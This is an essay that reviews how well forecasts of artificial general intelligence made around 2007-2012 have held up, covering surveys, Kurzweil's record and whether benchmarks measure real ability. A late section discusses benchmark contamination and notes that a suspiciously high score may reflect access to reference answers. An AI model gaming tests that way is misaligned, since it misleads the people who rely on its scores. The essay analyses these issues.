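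The other difficulty is that people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. If Brockman was right to announce it in September 2026, it came 14.7 years after Legg's post, between his mode and his median, which would be a very good forecast. AGI has not yet arrived by Hassabis's definition. Legg wrote only "human level AGI" in 2011, and he said in the interview that "human level" is rather vague, since a machine will be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

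According to The Decoder, Legg repeated his date in 2025, giving a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later. But a forecast like his should move later as time passes without AGI. Someone who held Legg's 2011 curve, and who thought AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, should by then have given about a 33% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, with a new median in late 2030. Legg's 50% means that he had become more optimistic, or that minimal AGI is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011. Both explanations seem plausible.

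In the same blog post, Legg predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language. It would have learned nearly all of this instead of following programmed rules, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had rudimentary learned versions of each ability, but nobody had combined them in one system. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could chat, describe pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it didn't process sound. Legg's forecast was off by about three years, but most researchers in 2011 would probably have found it absurd.

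Legg was also asked what milestone would put human-level AI within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn to play a wide range of games from what it perceives and carry its understanding from one game to another. "I think we'll be getting close," he said. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 fit the first part of this description quite well. They are less clear evidence that it can carry understanding between games, because it keeps nothing from one game for the next.

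### How did they think it would be built?

Bailey got the impression at the 2007 Summit that many would-be builders of AI wanted to raise one like a child. Sam Adams of IBM had worked on a system with the abilities of a three-year-old. Goertzel planned to release virtual babies and pets into Second Life, an online world where people built things and socialized, and let the users teach them. He chose a virtual world because robots were expensive, ordinary video games required little flexibility, and a huge number of users could teach the AI for free. He also argued, according to IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), that an AGI would need to apply what it learned in one context to another, and that a world with many different activities would give it practice.

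The virtual pets didn't lead to AGI. The idea of learning from a crowd has held up better, since language models did learn from millions of people, who didn't know they were teaching anything. But the models were trained on text people had already written, without a body or a childhood. Goertzel also spent much of his 2009 talk on the ambiguity of ordinary language, which the New Atlantis reporter found a weirdly low-level topic for such a grand occasion. It was a good problem to choose, because computers failed at ambiguous sentences of the Winograd kind for years afterwards, and a network that learned to handle them could also do a great deal else.

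Hassabis spoke in August 2010, a few months before DeepMind started. A magazine profile excerpted by SPE describes him, aged 34, hesitating before saying "AGI" aloud. He explained his approach in an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He thought it would be crazy to ignore the brain, but he wanted to copy its algorithms, not its wiring. He said that copying the wiring in detail was at least 50 years away from producing AGI. He planned to use brain scans and single-cell recordings to learn how the brain solves a problem, then write software that solves it the same way, in whatever form suits a computer.

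His central problem was how to get from perception to concepts. A program might recognize a picture, but there were no good algorithms for learning from it what a city is or how heavy something is.

Hassabis was right to bet against copying the brain's wiring, in the sense that AI has come a very long way without it. Two other speakers had argued for whole-brain emulation the year before, and no one is close to emulating a human brain. Hassabis was also right about machine learning, but it's more doubtful that he was right about neuroscience. DeepMind's early Atari program trained on replayed memories of its own play, which resembles something the hippocampus does, and his colleagues have often pointed to that link. But the transformer came out of work on machine translation, and its inventors weren't studying the brain.

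Progress on the problem of concepts also came in an unexpected way. Today's models can recognize a city in a photograph and estimate roughly how tall the towers are. They learned much of this from text by people who already had the concept of a city, so they partly skipped the step from raw perception to concept, which Hassabis wanted to understand. He had also asked how a system acquires knowledge, and he still raises more or less the same problem when he complains that models stop learning once they are released.

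Kurzweil was also interested in the brain, and was more confident that he understood it. His 2012 talk had the same title as his book of that year, *How to Create a Mind*, in which he argues that the neocortex is a hierarchy of some 300 million pattern recognizers that all work in basically the same way, and that software can work that way too. Gary Marcus criticized the book in The New Yorker under the headline "Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind," as Danaylov mentions in *Gary Marcus on AI* (2012). Kurzweil's general picture has held up reasonably well, since neural networks do build up layers of patterns from simple to complex. But that picture was already common among researchers, and nobody built today's systems from his account of the cortex.

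The year before, he had given a talk titled "From Eliza to Watson to passing the Turing Test." Watson was the IBM system that had just beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Its chief designer, David Ferrucci, and one of the champions it beat, Ken Jennings, spoke at the same Summit. Watson showed that a computer could get broad factual knowledge out of ordinary text, which was not obvious in 2011. But it worked by running many separate programs that searched documents and scored possible answers, and GPT-4.5 and other language models weren't developed from it.

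Kurzweil has consistently given 2029 as the date when a machine will pass the Turing test. He repeated this prediction in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil* in 2022, when the best chatbots were still easy to tell from humans. The date looks much more plausible now.

Legg also wrote about methods in a 2009 post, quoted in Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*. He thought computing power was unlikely to be what held AGI back, and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. He expected techniques such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis to yield, within ten years, generative models good enough to play the part of the cortex. Those techniques faded, but large language models are generative models and do much of what he wanted his to do, so he was right about the general type of model. He was more wrong about computing power, because much of the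 progress since has come from using vastly more of it on algorithms that changed less.

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, may have come closest of the speakers to describing how the AI of the 2020s would be built, though he wasn't forecasting AGI. *Finding the gorilla* (Pelican Crossing, 2012) reports his explanation that year of Google Translate, which compared documents that existed in several languages and built up statistics about which phrases matched. No one had programmed in any grammar, and the results were patchy. After hearing Norvig's cautious 2007 talk, a blogger had concluded in *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007) that Google would leave the AGI breakthrough to others. The blogger was half right, since people at Google invented the transformer in 2017 while trying to improve translation, but others at first did more with it.

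### A test for every possible mind

Legg's 2010 talk was about how to measure intelligence in a machine. It built on Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who turned their definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be anything that responds to actions and gives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and simpler environments get more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The sum runs over every environment a computer could produce.

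Nobody can calculate this, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. So Legg presented an approximation, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, which ran a program through more than 1,000 sample environments and scored it automatically. Bayesian Investor's *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010) calls Legg's talk the most interesting of the Summit and reports two reasons he gave for trusting the sample: different subsets of it produced similar scores, and a person who tried a few of the environments found some easy, some very hard and some incomprehensible.

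The blogger hoped that a few more months of work would produce a chart comparing each year's best AI with some smart humans, so that one could see when AI would overtake the humans. He also worried that someone would use the test to breed programs that scored well on it.

The chart never appeared in that form. Companies don't report an AIQ for new models, which is reasonable because the formula gives most weight to the simplest environments, whereas most people want to know how well a model handles practical work such as spreadsheets or patient care. Still, ARC-AGI-3 is very close to the idea of placing a system in many small worlds without instructions and comparing its results with people's. The worry that developers would breed programs for the test also came true in a milder form, as they now routinely train models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

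### Mitchell's barrier of meaning

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, spoke in 2012 about the "barrier of meaning" and gave no date. The phrase comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash through that barrier. Mitchell (2020) explains in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* that people actually understand the situations they meet, while even the best AI of the time lacked a humanlike grasp of the concepts its makers tried to teach it.

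At the Summit she emphasized analogy. According to Pelican Crossing, her examples were von Neumann comparing the brain to a computer and Darwin comparing evolution to economic competition. Much humor also works by analogy. She showed a clip of Watson picking the category "Chicks dig me" on *Jeopardy!*, which makes people laugh because they know what the words mean and know that Watson doesn't.

Mitchell later applied the argument to Legg. In 2018 she quoted his forecast that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s as an example of overconfidence, according to Mind Matters' *Machines just don't do meaning* (2018).

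As a prediction about performance, her argument did well for a decade but has done badly since. The language models that subtracted the small pears in 2024 could do the arithmetic but apparently did not understand the story, which is the kind of failure she described. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle is an analogy, in which one grid relates to its partner as a new grid relates to the answer, and leading models now solve almost all of them, though some of that may be due to practice. The Riemann proof is harder to explain away, since a system could hardly have completed such a long argument without grasping its concepts in some useful sense. A current model can also explain why the Watson clip is funny.

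One can still hold that the models don't "actually" understand. When Ferrucci was asked in 2011 whether Watson knew it had won, he said yes, "because I told it that it won," as Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* recounts. He was joking, but it is not easy to say what evidence would show a more serious kind of knowing. If the barrier is a limit on what AI can do, it has moved a long way since 2012, but it may instead concern what goes on inside, and the results mentioned here are little evidence about that. Mitchell's examples suggest a test between these two, which is whether AI has produced an analogy that changed how people think, as Darwin's did. It is hard to name one outside mathematics.

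### Did the people still arguing about AGI change their minds?

Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, so his 2007 talk makes odd reading. He had searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing the words "unlike previous," found that researchers had announced novelty at much the same rate since 1968, and took this as a sign that no great discovery was near. He also listed what AGI would need, as Farber (2007), in *Google co-evolving with the Web*, reports:

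- **Probabilistic first-order logic**, a formal language for general facts that may have exceptions. Language models have no such component.
- **Hierarchical representation**, for instance from pixels to lines to faces to people in a crowd. Neural networks learn this.
- **Learning** over both of these, from **lots of data**. Models do learn from enormous amounts of data, but without the formal logic.
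- **Online** learning, with continuous updates. The released models of 2023 didn't have it, and Hassabis says that today's don't either.
- **Efficiency**. Models need far more examples than people do.

Norvig thus announced AGI when roughly half the parts on his own list were missing. He had changed his mind about what AGI requires, perhaps reasonably, because such a list is only a guess about how to get a result.

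His view of how AGI would arrive hasn't changed. In 2007 he called the singularity "a period, not a point," and expected people to recognize AGI only in hindsight. He tells Info-Tech Research Group that there won't be a moment when everyone says AGI is here, because it will get better and people will get used to it. This prediction has probably held up better than anything else said at the Summits. He and Agüera y Arcas were themselves looking back at models already in use, and even Brockman couldn't say which model had crossed the threshold.

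Tyler Cowen spoke at the 2011 Summit about the "great stagnation," his thesis that the easy gains from technology had run out and that living standards in rich countries were growing slowly as a result. Fourteen years later he called o3 AGI. His thesis was about economic growth and his claim about o3 is about what a chatbot can do, so the two would conflict only if AGI had to affect the economy quickly, as Todd thinks it should.

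A second live report in The New Atlantis (2009) records no forecast about AI from Marcus. Marcus, who was a psychologist, talked about the defects of the human mind. He said people forget where they left their keys because brains don't store each memory at a fixed address as computers do, and that a change of wording can change people's opinions. He thought there was room for improvement, "if we dare." These defects resemble the faults he now finds in language models, which also garble facts and respond to irrelevant changes in a prompt. One reader of the book behind the talk wrote in *Gary Marcus’s Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* that it helped him understand Marcus's criticism of generative AI. Marcus seems to have judged first people and then language models against the same ideal of a mind with orderly, reliable memory, and found both lacking.

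Hassabis's tone has changed more than his views. In 2010 he hesitated to use the term "AGI," but in May 2026 he told an audience that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity," and he repeated the phrase at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) in June. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he admitted that he had chosen provocative words on purpose, to get governments and economists to prepare. He still expected AGI around 2030, but now thought 2029 was possible.

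## Did the forecasters of 2010 have real foresight?

Legg's forecast still looks reasonable after 15 years, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 for the Turing test looks far better than it did in 2010. But so many people have put a date on AGI that a few would look good by now even if nobody had any insight. A fair test of foresight also has to include the forecasts that have been forgotten.

### A database of 257 predictions

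Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, attempted this at the 2012 Singularity Summit. His talk, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), drew on 257 predictions about AI that MIRI had collected, going back to 1950. According to the paper behind the talk, which has the same title (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), 95 of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone had given a range.

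The predicted dates varied widely, and two experts could easily be 50 years apart. The most common prediction was that AI was about 20 years away. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala also checked a more cynical theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory seems to be wrong.

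Twenty years is a convenient answer because it makes the work sound worthwhile, but the forecaster's career may be over before anyone can check. Armstrong concluded that there was no evidence of experts having any advantage, which doesn't prove that they had none. Two groups can both tend to predict AGI in the same number of years while one is more accurate, and nobody could measure their accuracy without an AGI to compare the predictions with.

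His theoretical argument is stronger. Research on expert judgment finds that experts do best when they get quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but people who predict AGI get almost no such feedback.

### Steady work and insight

Armstrong distinguished between predicting "grind" and "insight." Grind is anything that will get done if enough people work on it for long enough. For example, a studio can estimate when it will finish the next Michael Bay blockbuster because it knows how long earlier ones took. His example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, and he asked whether anyone could guess when that would happen.

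Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later, and most forecasters had not expected results like it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of this kind, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was somewhat more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy."

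Armstrong was right that insight is hard to predict, but his distinction between insight and grind is less sharp than it was. OpenAI can give a model thousands of open problems and get progress on hundreds of them. Mathematical insight has become more like grind, because a company can partly produce it by using more computing power.

Armstrong's main complaint was about forecasts of the form "Moore's law, hence AGI." Moore's law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Forecasters would estimate when computers would match the brain's speed and give that as the date for AGI, without explaining how to make a fast computer intelligent. When an audience member asked for his own estimate, he gave an 80% range of 5 to 100 years, and people laughed.

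### What people at the conferences expected

Several surveys from those years covered AGI or something close to it. After the AGI-11 conference, Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed the participants two questions, and 60 people replied. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100. Each person used their own definition of AGI, because the question included the phrase "however I define it."

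For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at the Future of Humanity Institute's Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. They asked about machines that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity or social skills. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups about an easier target, machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The table gives the median dates.

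| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, polled 2012 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI-12 and a sister conference, 2012 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association, 2013 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors, 2013 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

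Most of the 10% dates have passed, but this is little evidence that the forecasts were wrong, because they gave a 90% chance that AGI would not have arrived by then. All the 50% dates are still at least 13 years away, so if AGI arrived this year, the typical respondent in every group, even at AGI-12, would have been too pessimistic.

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked whether Watson would win at *Jeopardy!*, which was settled within a month. The median answer was a 64.5% chance. Asked which milestones would show that human-level AI was within five years, one participant included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. If the proofs of 2026 meet that description, this participant should expect human-level AI by about 2031.

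### Who goes to an AGI conference?

A researcher who thought in 2012 that AGI was 200 years away had little reason to travel to Oxford to discuss it. Because of this selection bias, a survey of the people who did travel overstates how soon researchers in general expected AGI. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) adds that people tend to be too optimistic about how quickly their own projects will succeed, and many AGI researchers were trying to build what they were forecasting. But they had probably also thought about the question more than anyone else.

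Müller and Bostrom's results suggest that the bias was modest. The AGI-12 group's median forecast was 2040, and the most-cited authors' was 2050. The groups disagreed much more about methods. In the AGI-12 group, 46% thought that whole-brain emulation might contribute most to human-level AI, but none of the most-cited authors did.

People who reply to a survey are also a selected group. At AGI-12, 65% of the people invited replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. Two of these came from most-cited authors and gave earlier dates than their group's median, but two answers are far too few to support a conclusion.

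Toby Walsh objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 responses to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from leading AI researchers, while the largest group came from the AGI-12 conference. The survey's overall median of 2040, often quoted as the view of AI experts, is the same as the AGI-12 group's median and ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' median.

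In a 2018 poll at a conference on human-level AI, 37% of respondents expected it within ten years and only 2% thought it would never exist, according to the World Economic Forum. Selection bias is a good reason not to treat such a poll as the view of the whole field, but it doesn't mean the respondents were wrong.

### The mainstream came closer to their dates

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, began surveying researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), it invited 1,634 of them and 352 replied. The target was harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's, because unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers also answered a differently worded question about when machines could fully automate every occupation. The table gives the dates for a 50% chance.

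| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and its journal version. A separate survey from late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave 2060 for a similar target. AI Impacts published its latest results only in September 2026. The Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes the 1,580 responses that AI Impacts analyzed and notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

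The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer in the year after ChatGPT came out. By the end of 2024, mainstream researchers were predicting that a harder target would be met by 2042, about the same date the AGI-12 group had given 12 years earlier.

The two columns show that no single date deserves much weight. A machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the dates in the right column shouldn't be later, but they are, by 56 to 104 years. Most of these people work on something specific, such as computer vision, and probably made up an answer on the spot.

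Their forecasts for 32 narrower milestones are easier to check. Alexander graded them in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. The 2016 group did remarkably well at first sight, with as many milestones arriving early as late. For example, it correctly expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023. The 2022 group did terribly, with nine milestones arriving earlier than it expected and none later. It predicted that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though a program had already reached that level in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

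Alexander thinks people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, not a date. In both 2016 and 2022, they put something that seemed moderately hard five to ten years away. The forecast date for the median milestone slipped by three years over those six years, halfway between no slip, if forecasters had kept the same date, and six years, if they had kept the same number of years. If he's right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because the number of years it usually picked happened to lead to 2023.

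The biggest miss, which has become clear since Alexander wrote, was about mathematics. In 2016 researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans in 2021, but not to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals until 2066. By 2022 they had moved the date for the theorems to 2037, which was still more than ten years too late.

### Why does the 2026 panel still expect to wait until 2050?

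The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an even later date than the AI Impacts researchers. The panelists forecast when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, under a strict definition that covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming that this agreement comes before 2100. They gave that assumption an 80% chance, so their overall chances are about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures imply that AGI becomes more likely than not in roughly the late 2050s, since medians don't multiply exactly.

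On questions that have already resolved, the panel expected slower progress than occurred. The median expert also forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that would take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed on May 11, the testing organization METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

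Todd, himself a panelist, found the same thing elsewhere when he scored the predictions. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, but it reached 94% by September. Of the groups he compared, superforecasters predicted the slowest progress, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though he thinks anyone who read their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have done well.

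The forecasters badly underestimated two years of progress, but that doesn't mean 2050 is too late a date for AGI. Most of them correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and AGI as the panel defines it is closer to that kind of change than to a FrontierMath score. Still, their error gives little reason to trust their view of the next 24 years.

### How has Kurzweil done?

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions to have a track record. In 2010 he graded the 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct.

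Outsiders have been much harsher. Armstrong later recruited volunteers to grade the book's predictions, and they rated a little under half of those for 2009 as true or mostly true. They gave those ratings to only about a quarter of the predictions for 2019 and judged more than half to be plainly false.

Much of the gap between 86% and less than half comes from how generously one reads the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. He defended this by pointing out that people carried them in their pockets and on their belts. He was right that computers would become small and personal, but most readers in 1999 would have imagined computers sewn into a jacket.

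Some of his failed predictions for 2019 look better now. For example, he expected people to begin using automated personalities as companions and teachers, which describes the mid-2020s quite well. He seems to predict the direction of technology well but expect it too soon. If so, his prediction that AI would pass the Turing test in 2029 is unusual, because AI passed short versions of the test early.

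### Was it a sound extrapolation of computing power?

If Kurzweil and others succeeded because they extrapolated computing power correctly, their hardware forecasts should have been accurate, and AI should have improved mainly because computers became more powerful.

The best evidence that the forecasters of 2010 had foresight is how important computing power turned out to be. Alexander says that forecasters on Metaculus moved their dates for AGI sharply earlier in April 2022, when Google released a paper on its language model PaLM. PaLM's design was not much cleverer than GPT-3's, but Google had trained it with more computing power and it was better. One forecaster commented that the need for theoretical breakthroughs no longer blocked the process. Someone who said in 2010 that computing power would matter more than clever ideas would have been closer to the truth than most AI researchers.

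But nobody in 2010 could show why this would be so. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a forecast by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law passes this test well because it seems to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2027, Kurzweil's hardware curves would look the same, but his date for the Turing test would probably look hopeless. That date relied on an insight that Kurzweil's argument left out, as Armstrong had complained.

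His hardware forecasts were also inaccurate. He expected a laptop to match a brain, for example, and it didn't. Companies made up the difference by spending far more than he had assumed on data centers full of specialized chips.

A more careful extrapolation gave a later date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, of the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the brain, how quickly the price would fall and how much someone would be willing to pay. Alexander reports that her median estimate was 2052 and that she moved it to 2040 two years later. She had ten more years of evidence than the Summit speakers and was asking about AI that could do everything people can. If the same method can give 2029, 2040 or 2052, the date depends mostly on the assumptions.

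### Was it luck?

If the successes were luck, the predicted dates should be spread widely enough for some to fall near any year, and the lucky forecasters should do no better than other forecasters on their other predictions.

Because "about 20 years" is such a common forecast, a forecaster can easily be right by luck. About a third of forecasters put AGI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. If AGI arrived in 2026, everyone who said this between 2001 and 2010 would look prescient, and if it arrived in 2035, those who said it between 2010 and 2019 would instead. The forecasters of the 1960s who gave the same answer were wrong, and there is no sign that they reasoned any worse.

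Even a very old guess can coincide with a later advance. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and AI Impacts puts their median estimate for adult human-level intelligence at 50 years away. That gives 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, though nobody thinks the respondents foresaw it.

Armstrong's own estimate suggests that a good date requires little foresight. Suppose he put a 10% chance on each side of his range of 5 to 100 years, and his uncertainty had the same log-normal shape as Legg's. His median wait would then be about 22 years (the square root of 5 × 100), which is around 2035. He would have given AGI about a one in three chance of arriving by the end of 2026, compared with 43% on Legg's curve. If AGI had arrived, Legg would deserve only a little more credit than Armstrong, who was urging his audience to admit that they didn't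 know.

Luck explains less about Legg's other forecasts. He also described a "proto-AGI" in some detail, and his date for it was only about three years too early, which is hard to do by guessing. The habit of always predicting AGI in 20 years doesn't explain Kurzweil's forecast either, because he has kept the same date for more than two decades. However, Goertzel also kept to his date, and his prediction was wrong.

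### Were the targets too vague to miss?

If vagueness explains the successes, there should be fewer successes when the conditions are exact, and forecasters should grade themselves more generously than others do. Kurzweil's two sets of marks fit this pattern. So does the AGI-11 survey, since anyone who answered "before 2030" can still choose a definition of AGI that makes the answer right.

Researchers given the same written definition of AGI can still disagree about whether it has arrived. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.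 About a fifth of these researchers would therefore say that a forecaster from 2010 who had named 2026 was right.

But vague wording can't explain why mainstream researchers so often predicted progress too late. Proving theorems worthy of a top journal is a fairly exact target, and their predictions for it were decades too late. The optimists of 2010 were usually wrong about how someone would build AGI, and their exact dates deserve little credit. They were right, though, that AI could improve much faster than most of the field believed, and they said so when it was embarrassing.

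## Have critics raised the standard, or do the tests measure too little?

People who expected fast progress often accuse skeptics of changing the rules by saying, whenever AI passes a test, that the test never mattered. Skeptics answer that the tests were only ever indirect signs of general intelligence, and that a test can mislead when applied to machines even if it is reliable for people. Both claims can be true, and there is good evidence for each.

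### "Whatever machines haven't done yet"

The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the first accusation its best-known wording around 1970. People usually quote him as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, but his *CV* gives the original as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He was describing people who think intelligence is part of what makes humans unique, and who therefore have to conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do doesn't require intelligence. This pattern is known as the AI effect.

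Chess is the usual example of a shifting standard. People equated it with thinking until Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and then it suddenly seemed less important. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's explanation that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" to preserve their own distinction. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in March 2025, but this barely made the news. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a replacement in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that the traditional test can't reliably detect AGI. The Skeptic published *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* that September.

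Some researchers gave up on the Turing test even earlier. According to Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, they called it broken because their own very limited machines had passed restricted versions, although no reported trial had followed all of Turing's conditions. ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* reports that Chen and colleagues see the same habit in critics of language models, who retreat a little after each success and predict that the models will fail at the next step.

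The way people make benchmarks adds to the effect. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions on subjects such as Biblical Hebrew and the tendons of hummingbirds. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) explains that the exam's makers tried every question on leading models and threw out any that a model could answer. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when the exam came out in early 2025, but this filtering had almost guaranteed a low score.

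Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that in September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which runs the exam, replaced some easy questions with harder ones in a rolling edition. That makes sense for comparing models, but it is a poor way to judge how far AI is from human ability, because models score low at first on each new exam of this kind, however good they have become.

### What a good score predicts in a person

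Suppose a school gives applicants a vocabulary quiz. Nobody there much cares whether they know the word "laconic." The quiz is useful because of an inference:

1. People who know many rare words have usually read a lot, so they also tend to write well.
2. This applicant knows many rare words.
3. So she probably writes well.

The first step relies on a correlation between quiz scores and writing ability, which lets the school forecast an applicant's writing from the quiz with little extra work. If the correlation were 0.6, an applicant who scored two standard deviations above average on the quiz would, on average, be 1.2 standard deviations above average at writing (0.6 × 2).

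But the correlation exists because most people pick up rare words by reading. An applicant who memorized the word list would get the same score, but it wouldn't predict how well they write. A language model isn't from the population that produced the correlation, so although it may well write beautifully, the figure of 0.6 is no reason to expect it to.

Riemer and Peter apply this argument to the bar exam, which a model could pass without being able to counsel a nervous client. An AGI-09 respondent had made the same point about third-grade exams.

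Riemer and Peter go too far when they conclude that an exam taken by AI "measures only performance on the test itself." Models that were good at competition mathematics went on to prove new theorems, so some of the skill carried over. Researchers can study how much carries over, and to which tasks.

Studies comparing models with people have had mixed findings so far. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and the model DeepSeek-R1 on 160 problems about finding the most likely explanation for something. People got 78.8% right overall, but only 47.8% of the problems the model got wrong. If the model had simply memorized the answers, we wouldn't expect it to fail where people do. But *CogGym* (2026) compared models with people across many published psychology experiments and found that the models' answers were still far from people's.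 The models were too confident, and their judgments varied too little.

### Where the prediction fails for machines

Training on material similar to a test can unintentionally inflate a model's score. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that its models' training data might have included those flaws, so it built a new version using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

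The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. And 39% is still impressive, especially since Astra also found two previously unknown flaws. But 100% was a very poor forecast of how Astra would do on next month's flaws.

Deliberate preparation for a known test is harder to assess because it can also lead to real learning. Riemer and Peter compare the rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam to cramming, but anyone who crammed for that exam would have to learn a great deal. The best score was 38.3% when they wrote in January 2026, and by September Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% with tools.

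An unusually high score might be the best sign of cheating. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. If the other subjects had the same error rate, which nobody has shown, a model that reasoned perfectly would score about 84%, and one that scored 95% would probably have had access to the reference answers.

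The remaining problem is uneven ability, which would exist even if nobody had trained a model on anything like the test. People who can do research mathematics can also count mugs, but an AI system may do the mathematics and still miscount the mugs.

### Counting mugs

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of such easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

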